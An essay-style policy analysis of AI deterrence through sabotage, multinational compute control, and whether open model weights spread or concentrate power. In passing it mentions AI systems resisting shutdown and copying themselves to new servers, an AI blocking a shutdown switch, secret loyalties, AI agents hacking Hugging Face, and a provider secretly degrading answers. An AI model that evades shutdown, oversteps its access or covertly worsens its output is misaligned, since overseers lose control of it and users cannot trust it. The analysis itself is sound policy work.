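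Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) questions whether states could detect a rival's progress reliably enough for deterrence to work. Spies can watch chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, architectures and ways of learning from data, which are harder to observe. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost considerably less to develop than frontier models in the United States, and officials from two administrations said it had surprised them. A breakthrough might also happen before spies could report it. Monitoring the labs is difficult too, because at least a dozen American labs were developing frontier models when Arnold wrote, some across several sites, and leading Chinese labs are hard to infiltrate.

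Misjudging a rival's progress could be disastrous. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and sabotage the project needlessly. Or it might not notice a new architecture until it was too late to respond. If both countries know that such mistakes are possible, each may want to strike first because it expects the other to. The forum post *towards mutually assured cooperation* argues that people will probably recognise a decisive capability only in hindsight, and recommends a shared programme under multilateral oversight instead of deterrence.

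Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are partly right, since a frightened government may attack whether or not it has a doctrine. But MAIM also gives states a new reason to hide their progress. AI companies now advertise their best results to attract customers and investors. If a good result could provoke sabotage, their governments would want them to keep quiet. Arnold expects states to also spread false information to look less advanced. They would also resist foreign spies, who might steal methods as well as monitor progress.

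Estimates of the warning time differ. David Abecassis of MIRI thinks a recursion could be over in days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections suggest it would take months to years. The warning time may be shorter the longer restraint has lasted, because accumulated chips and research findings would let a defector move faster, as Forethought argued about Plan A.

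### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and Khoja say sabotage is clearly justified if a huge fleet of AI systems is designing the next generation with no people involved. But a developer can approach this point gradually, through steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem". AI already seems to speed up research at Anthropic, and no rival state has publicly treated that as a reason for sabotage.

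Outsiders would also find it hard to see that a developer had crossed the line. Internet traffic can help distinguish training from serving customers, but a data centre running automated researchers might look much like one doing ordinary training. An outsider would probably need a spy inside the company or an inspector in the building.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still affect how people behave. Governments could start with a vague threat and clarify it in talks. If the talks failed, an early act of sabotage would show that a rival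 had gone too far.

The power grid is a weak comparison because everyone would know if it went down, and the only doubt is how the United States would respond. With AI, a rival might be unsure both whether another state had crossed the line and what would follow. Courts can also settle disagreements about what is reasonable, but two governments that disagree about a data centre have no judge. The case for talks is stronger, because a warning that a government has explained several times is less likely to come as a surprise, even if its exact limit stays vague.

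### If defences improve

MAIM requires AI projects to stay easy to damage, but developers could move data centres underground, spread training over many sites or build much better defences against hackers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence over racing, warns that AI-driven surveillance may also make covert sabotage harder. If defences stopped both covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

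Hendrycks and Khoja regard the cost of these defences as part of the deterrent, because a state that pays for them has less to spend on research. They would also like states to agree not to build the most provocative defences. But their nonproliferation policy requires labs to keep terrorists and thieves away from model weights, and much of the security that keeps out a thief also keeps out a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic is already using part of its current delay to improve the security of its weights, which is sensible protection against theft but also makes the company a little harder to sabotage. To preserve the deterrent, a state would have to protect its models from theft while leaving the computers that run them exposed to attack. That may be possible if the attack is by missile, but it is much harder if it is a cyberattack.

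### The danger of escalation

Sabotage could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent. In 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese cyberattack on a major American AI project would risk such a response, and a missile strike would carry a greater risk. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could strengthen that preference by promising massive retaliation, protecting its data centres and hiding its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without strong coordination.

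Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think this description better fits the state trying to dominate everyone else, and regard sabotage as self-defence. They concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to change as governments understand the danger. Until then, most of the world would probably regard a state that fired on a data centre as the aggressor.

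Data centres also have civilian uses. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to distinguish destabilising projects from consumer services, but a company can move chips from one use to the other without building anything new. An attack that disabled a dangerous project could therefore also cut off services to hospitals and businesses in countries that had nothing to do with it. Building data centres far from cities would protect residents, but customers would still lose the services they depend on.

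### Sharing the threat among more states

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy is a 2026 proposal to bring more countries into the regime. It would place most frontier compute in a few secure sites under an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources. This organisation is modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, in which a common authority ran the two industries for six countries and a council of their governments could constrain it on important decisions. The new organisation would develop advanced AI, and members would use that AI for approved purposes. Computing power would eventually be divided by a quota based partly on population and need.

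According to the proposal, ordinary MAIM leaves too much competition in place. Two states with equally good models could still race to automate their economies and armies, and the one that removed people from decisions fastest might win. The organisation would try to prevent such a race by monitoring how members use AI as well as how they develop it.

A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could stop AI development by remotely switching off the organisation's computers, even if the organisation objected. A small country would have a real vote, and a high enough threshold would prevent most stoppages for selfish reasons. With ten members, a 30% rule would require three to agree. If each had an independent 5% chance of wanting a stoppage in a given year, as in the earlier example of jointly held chip keys, the chance that at least three did would be about 1%. Three close allies could still abuse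 the rule.

States would also keep the right to attack the sites as a last resort, in case someone captured the organisation or disabled the switches. Only countries with suitable weapons could use this right, so members would be more equal in the vote than in a crisis. The power to build advanced AI would be as concentrated as in any single project, but states would share the decision to permit it much more widely than under MAIM, as long as they settled matters by vote before anyone attacked.

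More independent holders of the threat would make it a better deterrent but also a more dangerous one. Suppose that each state able to sabotage a given project has a 42% chance of detecting and stopping a real bid for dominance, as in the earlier example, and a 2% chance each year of attacking by mistake. The 2% is also invented. If the states act independently, the chances are:

| States able to sabotage the project | Chance that at least one stops a real bid | Chance of at least one mistaken attack in a year |
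|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 2% |
| 2 | 66% | 4% |
| 4 | 89% | 8% |
| 8 | 99% | 15% |

Four states would be enough to exceed the 83% needed for deterrence, but the chance of at least one mistaken attack over ten years would be about 55%. The benefit would be smaller in practice because allies share intelligence and may all miss the same thing.

Establishing this regime could be more dangerous than the regime itself. Under the proposal, European countries would first form a coalition and strengthen the French and British nuclear forces. They would then warn every state, including the United States, that they might intervene if it developed advanced AI outside a cooperative framework. The author argues that even a missile strike on American data centres need not lead to nuclear war, partly because Russia has not used nuclear weapons in response to Ukrainian strikes on its territory. But Ukraine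 was defending itself against an invasion, whereas France would be attacking an ally over a danger that the ally might deny. The author is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

A shared switch could give smaller countries much of the proposal's fairness without a national right to attack. Requiring a vote makes one government's mistake less likely to matter, whereas if each government could strike alone, any such mistake could start a war. But without that right, members would have no remedy if the organisation, which would hold most of the world's advanced AI, learned to block the switch.

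## Whether published model weights spread power

The schemes described so far all give someone control over AI, through a licence, a veto, a chip key or a threat of attack. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up its control over that model, because anyone can download the file and neither the developer nor a government can then recall every copy. Many companies and researchers therefore see open weights as the best remedy for concentrated power. Critics reply that a free model still needs expensive chips, and that its users still have to wait for someone else to build the next one.

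### The case for publishing

Governments were beginning to discuss licences for large models when Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, published *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). Howard argued that licences would keep powerful models from most people, but rich organisations could still train their own and unscrupulous ones could steal them through blackmail or bribery. The few groups that had such models might become more powerful than any state. He wanted governments to support open-source development instead.

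More than 200 companies and other organisations signed Microsoft's open letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. It argues that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. Many firms can offer the same model, so they have to compete, as do the makers of chips and applications. According to the letter, customers also keep control of their data and can change suppliers. Outside researchers can look for faults in open models, while reliance on a few closed ones would create single points of failure.

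Companies can also change how closed models behave in ways users may not notice. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, by Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, describes an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen some answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski is troubled less by the policy than by Anthropic's assumption that it had the right to make the decision. He warns of a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do advanced work only if a few companies let them.

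A university that ran a published model on its own computers would be safe from a policy like this. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the same benefit, that a provider cannot change or withdraw a published model once people are using it. AISI sells no models, so it has less of an interest in the matter than the companies that signed the letter.

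The strongest part of the case that published weights spread power is that a publisher cannot stop a model from working once others have the file. The one legal limit is the licence. Epoch AI classes some published models, including Google's Gemma 4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, as open weights with restricted use, and the publisher might sue a company that broke the licence.

### What weights pass on, and what they don't

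Suppose a company publishes a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At one byte (8 bits) per parameter, the file takes up 1.05 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need at least 14 chips. The model also needs working memory for each conversation. Its owner would probably use two standard servers with eight chips each, which leaves 230 gigabytes for this. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025.

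A hospital group or a university could afford that, or rent the chips by the hour. It could also compress the parameters to 4 bits each, which usually lowers quality somewhat, so that the weights fit on seven chips. Individuals have to wait for smaller models. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year.

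Running a model for a whole country takes far more chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used half its compute to serve its billion users, which came to a little under a thousandth of an H100 per person. If the published model needed about as much compute per user as OpenAI's, the two servers could support about 18,000 people. To offer the model to 50 million people, a government would need around 43,500 chips. They would cost about $1.4 billion at the 2025 price, not including buildings or electricity.

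Training a comparable model from scratch is less feasible. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, published in January 2026. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, the 16 chips would need about 29 years for that run and more than 300 years for one the size of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5.

Adapting a published model is much cheaper. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, between June 2020 and August 2025. They found a growing group of developers who compress, adapt and repackage other people's models. Publishing weights therefore spreads some of the power to build models. But a download does not include chips, staff who know which experiments failed, or, increasingly, the training data. Models that disclosed their training data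 accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025.

Missing data also limits how far outsiders can inspect open models. They can test a model's behaviour and study its internal calculations, which they usually cannot do with a closed model, but they often cannot check what its developer trained it on. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that without the data and code, users may be unable to audit or change a model fully, and the publisher's design decisions become everyone's defaults. Most models with published weights do not meet the organisation's stricter definition of open-source AI.

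Inspectors could still use a published model from an unrelated developer to look for secret loyalties in a government's AI. The published model would be some months behind, so it might be too weak for the job. It could also carry a secret loyalty of its own into every product people built on it.

### How far behind published models are

The value of a published model depends on how much better the closed ones are. Several tests from 2026 put the best published models four to seven months behind:

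| Test | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, many benchmarks combined | The best available on each day from January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, 70 short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated attack on a company network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber tests combined | GLM-5.3, result of October 2026 | 6–7 months |
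| Epoch AI, reasoning about furniture assembly | Several, result of September 2026 | About 7 months |

To get the general figure, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day, found the last date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better, and averaged the gaps. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the results and used a lenient test, counting the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model had to have the higher score outright, the average lag would be six months.

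The gap between open and closed models may be larger than measured. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and that leading labs do not always release their most capable models. The forum post *How far behind are open models* compares the two kinds of test and finds that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because people who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosts, which may serve a degraded version.

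Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks, which range from work for technically minded beginners to work for specialists with more than ten years' experience. On the simulated attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Claude Opus 4.5. AISI treats the attack result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that length.

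AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so open models were catching up on its tests, but that trend may not have continued. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that, in a joint British and American evaluation, Moonshot's next major model led the open models on offensive cyber tasks but was still far behind the leading American models. Epoch AI's later cyber result also shows a longer lag than AISI's short tasks did, though the tests differ too much for a firm comparison.

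A six-month lag matters little to a hospital that wants to summarise patient records, but a great deal to a government that fears a rival's cyberattacks or a developer whose competitor is automating AI research.

### Who uses published models, and who earns from them

Open models are often said to account for 20% of usage but only 4% of revenue. The Open Source Initiative attributes both figures to Mozilla's *State of Open Source AI* report of July 2026, but Mozilla's announcement of that report puts usage at "roughly a third", with the same 4% of revenue. The 20% matches an older study by Nagle and Yue. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025) used data from the model marketplace OpenRouter for May to September 2025. In that data, closed models processed about 80% of the tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) and took about 96% of the revenue.

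The 20% figure is out of date even for OpenRouter, where later counts are higher. *State of AI* (2026) found that open models had reached about a third of tokens by late 2025, mostly because of Chinese models, whose weekly share rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz puts the open-model share at 69.1% in a snapshot from around July 2026.

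But OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the world's spending on model access, and it attracts customers who want to switch between models. Its data exclude subscription chatbots such as ChatGPT and everyone who runs an open model on their own machines. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter for their study but rejected it, partly because its data over-represent models that developers cannot easily rent elsewhere. The growth on OpenRouter is probably real, but nobody knows what share of all AI use goes to open models.

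Open models' 4% share of revenue mostly reflects their low prices. In *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, Eastwood reports that closed models on OpenRouter cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. At those prices, open models with a fifth of the tokens would bring in about 3% of the revenue. Low prices benefit buyers but leave publishers little money for their next model. Publishers may not even receive the 4%, because anyone can host a published model and charge for it.

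In 2025 most buyers on OpenRouter chose closed models over cheaper open ones. Nagle and Yue estimate that customers worldwide could have saved $24.8 billion that year by switching to open models that cost less and scored better. Nagle (2025) suggests in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* that customers stayed with closed models because switching is costly, because they trusted well-known brands, and because closed providers can offer contractual guarantees. Some also worried about using Chinese models. Nagle advises the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, and he still thinks open models keep prices down. By his figures, the direct effect was small, since without open models their users would have paid only $350 million to $1.23 billion more, at most a few per cent of the market. That range leaves out any price cuts that closed providers made to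 keep their customers.

Open models now exert more competitive pressure than DeepSeek's celebrated R1 did. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) says that hardly anyone had used R1 for valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites evidence that American firms are moving work to Chinese models. It also quotes one developer's estimate that an hour of assisted coding costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek.

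The same paper concludes that this competition mainly affects the model itself, which is one part of a larger bundle. A company may keep its customers through its distribution, its private data, or the software that coordinates the model's work. Mozilla considers this software, which it calls the "harness", the most important of the three, and points out that it controls what an AI system can see, remember and do. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models, but only 51% had put one into a finished product or service, compared with 63% for closed models. Mozilla's survey partner blamed missing tools and support more than model quality.

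### How free models can strengthen large companies

Free models make the chips and data centres that run them more valuable. Among those who signed the July letter are Nvidia and AMD, which design AI chips, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave, which rent out computing power. They can earn money from an open model whoever trained it. Industry leaders OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX signed too, alongside smaller companies such as Cohere and Perplexity. The signatures suggest that many powerful companies expect to stay powerful if weights are open, though that does not make the letter's arguments wrong.

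If all customers switched to open models overnight, power would move from the companies that build models to those that own the hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose most of their income, but the companies that rent them chips would rent those chips to others. The same five companies would still own most of the world's AI compute, and Nvidia would still supply most of the chips.

A customer can, however, move an open model from one host to another. Nagle and Yue describe several specialised hosts, such as Together AI and Groq, that offer the same open models and compete on speed and price. The ability to switch limits any single host's power over its customers, but it would not help a customer whom every host refused, for instance on a government's orders.

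Critics also point out that a small group supplies the models that matter. The Open Source Initiative reports that about 200 models, or 0.01% of those on Hugging Face, receive nearly half of all downloads. According to Longpre and colleagues, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40–60% of downloads before late 2022, but by 2025 developers outside the top 20 had more than half, even when each adapted model was credited to the developer of the original. In these figures, however, a download of a small image tool counts the same as a download of a leading language model. Longpre and colleagues also think that DeepSeek and Qwen may be the start of a new consolidation.

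Scientists' choices are more concentrated. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined research papers that used language models. Among papers that relied on a single model family, Alibaba's Qwen made up 49.9% of the open-weight choices. Qwen appeared in 22% of these papers and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss in 0.7%. Chinese models accounted for 60.5% of open-weight use. The leading open models in the 2026 cyber tests were also Chinese, made by Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

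A Brazilian company that moves from Claude to Qwen therefore comes to depend on a Chinese supplier instead of an American one. This dependence is milder, because Alibaba cannot take back the weights it has published. But Alibaba still decides what the next Qwen can do and whether to publish it.

Companies that publish model weights have often stopped doing so. OpenAI made openness part of its identity when it was founded, but said in 2023 that this had been wrong, as Chatham House recounts. The French company Mistral started as an open-source lab in 2023 but kept its Mistral Large model closed early the next year. Meta, whose Llama models did much to make open weights popular, withheld the weights of Muse Spark in April 2026. Even Alibaba offers some models, such as Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, only through a paid interface, according to Epoch AI. Companies can also return to publishing weights,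 as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in August 2025.

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, help explain these reversals. Using an economic model fitted to Hugging Face data, they estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. Companies publish mainly for long-term advantage, so a company that no longer expects one has little reason to continue. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, adds that open developers may be relying on closed companies' spending by distilling their models, and that Chinese labs may be receiving state subsidies, though outsiders can hardly tell how much. American companies' new safeguards could reduce distillation, and the Chinese government could end any subsidies.

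If all publishers stopped releasing weights today, people would keep the models they had, but those models would soon fall further behind. In early 2026, open models trailed the frontier by an average of 8 points on Epoch AI's index, and the frontier rises by about 15 points a year. After one year the gap would be about 23 points, unless outsiders improved the old models themselves.

### When publishing spreads power

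Publishing a model's weights spreads the power to use AI more widely than letting only the developer run the model. It also removes the developer's power to decide who may use that model. This holds despite critics' objections about who owns the chips, because a university with 16 chips is better off with a model that nobody can switch off than with no model.

The largest companies can download the model too, and they can run far more copies of it than the university can. Each copy of the trillion-parameter model needs two servers, or 16 chips. OpenAI's total compute at the end of 2025, including what it used for research, equalled about 1,743,000 H100s, enough for roughly 109,000 copies. While people mainly use AI to help with their own work, this difference is tolerable, and the supporters of open weights have the better argument. A doctor with one good assistant gains little from a second.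 But if AI systems come to do most research or run most businesses by themselves, a company that can run 100,000 copies would have that many workers to the university's one. The critics would then be right that power depends on who has the most chips.

The effect of publishing weights also depends on how fast AI progresses. While followers keep catching up, a published model that is six months behind the leaders still limits what they can charge and whom they can exclude. If automated research gave one company a permanent lead within those six months, publication would come too late to restrain it. That company could also use its rivals' published models in its research while keeping its own private.

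Publication also has to continue, preferably by organisations that would not all stop for the same reason. At present the main publishers of leading models are in one country, under one government. Some models may be too dangerous to publish. For those, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) looks at other ways to pursue the aims of openness, including more limited forms of sharing.

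Konwinski wants governments and philanthropists to fund a research commons that would give scientists from many institutions frontier-scale compute and access to the best models. This would address both the shortage of chips and the dependence on a few companies. The July letter also calls for policymakers to expand startups' and researchers' access to compute. A commons with its own chips would be more independent than one that ran on government credits at commercial clouds.

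Konwinski accepts that such a commons could not match the largest labs' budgets, and he puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions. Staying a few months behind the frontier is cheaper. On the same assumptions as before, 2,000 H100s could repeat Kimi K2.5's training run in about 12 weeks, and buying them at the 2025 price would cost around $60 million. Failed experiments, data and salaries would add a great deal to that, but a few medium-sized countries could afford the total together. They would have a reason to keep publishing weights even when doing so no longer helped anyone sell chips.

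## Published weights during a pause

A government that orders a pause can halt a training run or tell a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own servers, but it can't do either to a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Publishing a model's weights permanently ends the developer's power over it, which is why supporters of publication see it as a remedy for concentrated power, but it also ends the government's power over that model.

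### Why nobody can reverse a release

Barnett rates the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI by how hard each would be to reverse. Recovery would be difficult if AI chips spread to places nobody tracks, and almost impossible if a developer published the weights of a "catastrophically dangerous" model. Barnett uses this term for a model that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build another model that could, or be modified to do either.

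The weights of a leading open model fit on an ordinary hard drive. If a developer shared them with only a small group, governments might still stop the weights from spreading, but could hardly verify that nobody had made another copy. After a public release, governments can control only the hardware that runs the model.

The trillion-parameter model described earlier runs on 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. A compressed version needs only seven, which cost about $220,000 at the 2025 price. Inspectors would have to register every cluster of that size and check what its owner ran on it. If small models keep improving at their recent rate, an equally capable one would fit on a consumer graphics card within about a year, and inspectors would have to check gaming computers too.

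To prevent this, Barnett suggests that governments restrict small buyers' purchases of AI chips and encourage them to rent computing power from large providers. The chips would then stay where inspectors could find them. But a university that has to rent its chips can lose access to them, so it would no longer have the independence that makes published weights attractive.

A small cluster can do only limited harm. One copy of a model could explain how to make a pathogen, if the model had that capability. Automating a company's research would take thousands of copies, and the large clusters needed to run them would still be under inspection. Barnett's most extreme case is a dangerous model that can copy itself to new servers and resist attempts to shut it down. He cites a RAND report that considers electromagnetic pulses and shutting down internet infrastructure as countermeasures, and warns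 that even these might fail.

Barnett does not consider existing models catastrophically dangerous, and under his plan people could keep using them. Future models would be harder to judge. He says nobody can reliably recognise the point of no return in advance, so governments should act early. But his definition also covers models that someone could turn into tools for building dangerous AI, and a cautious official could use it to refuse almost any strong model.

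### Three pauses compared

What a pause does to open models depends on who has to stop. Suppose that the best open models are four months behind the frontier, as Epoch AI estimated for early 2026, and that their developers keep their speed unless the pause binds them. After a year, the position would be:

| What the pause stops | Open developers' best model | What the public can download |
|---|---|---|
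| Training by the leading companies | Eight months past the frozen frontier | The same model |
| All frontier training | Four months behind | A model four months behind, or a better one if a leader publishes |
| All frontier training, and publication | Four months behind | Whatever was public on the first day |

In the first case, open models match the frozen frontier after four months, or six by Epoch AI's stricter count. If the rule caps capability instead of listing companies, open developers also have to stop there, and everyone can download a model as good as the leaders'. Developers who learn from the leaders' models would slow down once nobody was ahead of them.

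This kind of pause spreads the power to use AI most widely, but it also helps attackers. At present, a software company can pay to use a closed model that is months ahead of anything a criminal can download, and find flaws in its own products before criminals do. The company loses that head start once open models catch up.

When the pause binds everyone, the gap stays at four months. A leading company could still close it in a day by publishing its frozen model. A company ranked fourth, for example, could no longer overtake its rivals by training a better model, but it might give its model away to take customers from them and earn money from other services.

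If a pause also banned publishing weights, no newcomer could train a comparable model or download one. The companies that already had frontier models would then decide who could use them and at what price.

### Who could stop publication

An American pause that bound only American companies would be of the first kind, because the strongest open models come from China. Whether improved versions of these models were still published would then depend on the Chinese government and a few Chinese companies, and both took steps in late 2026 that could restrict publication.

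On 16 October, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that companies would need a licence to export the weights of a model that has at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, or ranks in the top ten of a leaderboard. The draft would ban exports of AI with strong offensive cyber abilities, such as executing malicious code and replicating itself. Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies while the government decides on the final rules, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

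The draft is milder than this list suggests. It would exempt open-source technology that is already public, and exports involving open-source AI could receive licences automatically, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) adds that foreigners could still use certain Chinese AI services through apps and programming interfaces. But Beijing could later stop issuing licences automatically. It would then decide whether to permit publication, and foreign users who now run Chinese models themselves might have to rent access from Chinese companies.

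DeepSeek published its own rules on 3 December. They compare each new model with existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three levels:

- DeepSeek may publish a model that is weaker than the best open model in an area, once it passes the safety tests.
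- A model that matches or beats the best open model needs further analysis, safeguards and approval.
- If a model reaches the global frontier, DeepSeek may publish the weights only with documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin.

DeepSeek tests the models without the filters that protect its online service, because people who download the weights would not have those filters either.

If only American companies paused, DeepSeek's models could reach the third level just as they caught up with the paused American models, and the company might then withhold the weights. An internal ethics committee makes that decision. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the committee has at least seven members, all from DeepSeek's teams, and invites outside experts when necessary. Users and foreign governments have no vote on the committee, and DeepSeek can change the policy.

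Members of Congress have proposed both restricting risky models and promoting American open ones. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, House members unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would also override state AI laws. That same month, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

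A power to block models works best before publication. After that, officials could order American cloud companies to stop hosting a model, but they could not switch off private copies. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after developers lose control of the weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

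### Monopoly or backlash

Both supporters and opponents of a publication ban say they want to prevent concentrated power, but they expect it to arise in different ways:

| | A ban creates a monopoly | Publication causes a backlash |
|---|---|---|
| How it starts | The best models stay with the few companies that have them | Someone uses a published model to do serious harm |
| What follows | Customers have no comparable model to switch to | Officials cannot recall the model, so they monitor chips and users |
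| How power concentrates | The companies set the terms and can refuse people | The state controls more than it would have under a ban |
| What has to be true | Older open models are poor substitutes, and the companies do not compete hard with one another | The model adds something attackers could not get elsewhere, and the state would not have tightened control anyway |

There is good evidence that companies rely on open models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) discusses a November congressional report, which found that 60% of American requests on OpenRouter in August, measured in tokens, went to open models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A ban would deprive such companies of a cheap source of new models.

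How much they would lose depends on whether the leading companies also pause. If everyone stops training, today's open models stay about four months behind and remain reasonable substitutes. If the leading companies keep training under a publication ban, those models soon become much worse substitutes. The monopoly argument is therefore much stronger against a publication ban that comes without a training pause or continues after one ends. Even then, several companies would have frontier models, so prices would rise sharply only if those companies stopped competing.

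A rule could also have the effect of a ban without being one. For instance, publishers could not comply with a law that required them to guarantee that nobody could remove a model's safeguards, because no known technique reliably prevents removal. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which has never published a model's weights, says it opposes a blanket ban. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, replies that the company wants to ban everything that makes open-weight models good.

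The evidence for the first step of the backlash argument is weaker. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, listed ways to misuse open models, including scams, fake sexual images and help with hacking, but called for research into how much such models help criminals. AISI's cyber tests show what open models can do, but not whether anyone has used them to do it.

The lack of recorded harm proves little, however, because misuse of open models is hard to see. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations. The company noticed because the hackers were using its service, and it closed their accounts. If they had run an open model on their own chips, no provider would have been monitoring their use.

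The claim that a scare leads to central control has more support. House members unveiled their bill within two weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. China's Commerce Ministry defended its draft controls by citing the risk that criminals or other non-state groups would attack critical infrastructure. But OpenAI owned and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a ban on publishing weights would not have prevented that scare.

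If a published model caused a disaster, the state's response could well be harsher than a ban, even if officials stayed calm. Restraining the developer would no longer be enough, so the government would have to find everyone who might be running the model, which means monitoring small clusters. This part of the backlash argument is strong, but it applies only to models dangerous enough to justify such a search.

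### Resilience or nonproliferation

Some critics of publication bans would rather prepare for misuse than try to restrict access to models. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call restricting access nonproliferation, a term that also covers the controls on chips and weights that accompany MAIM. They think such controls will be hard to enforce as costs fall and knowledge of how to build models spreads. They also argue that controls leave society dependent on a few providers, so that one failure can affect everyone.

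They recommend resilience, which means improving society's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from harm, whoever has the technology. A model used to write a persuasive email often has no way to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. An email filter is better placed to stop the fraud because it can check for suspicious links and unfamiliar senders. Similarly, governments could fund repairs to widely used software and require companies that make DNA to screen their orders.

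This policy would leave many people with the power to use AI and would not require an official to approve each model. The open letter published by Microsoft makes the related argument that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to find and repair weaknesses. Open models are useful because defenders can run them on confidential code without sending it to another company. But the letter does not measure whether open models have helped defenders more than attackers.

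Just Security adds that export controls may buy time but can no longer determine who leads in AI, because developers worldwide now adapt open models. That is a good argument against using controls to preserve a national lead, but it is less relevant to whether a government should delay a model that could help someone make a weapon, since buying time may be the whole purpose of that delay.

Defences often reach people late. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had released a patch for the underlying flaw two months earlier, but not all the hospitals had installed it. A four-month lag between closed and open models gives defenders some warning of what attackers will soon have, but many organisations need longer than that to replace old systems.

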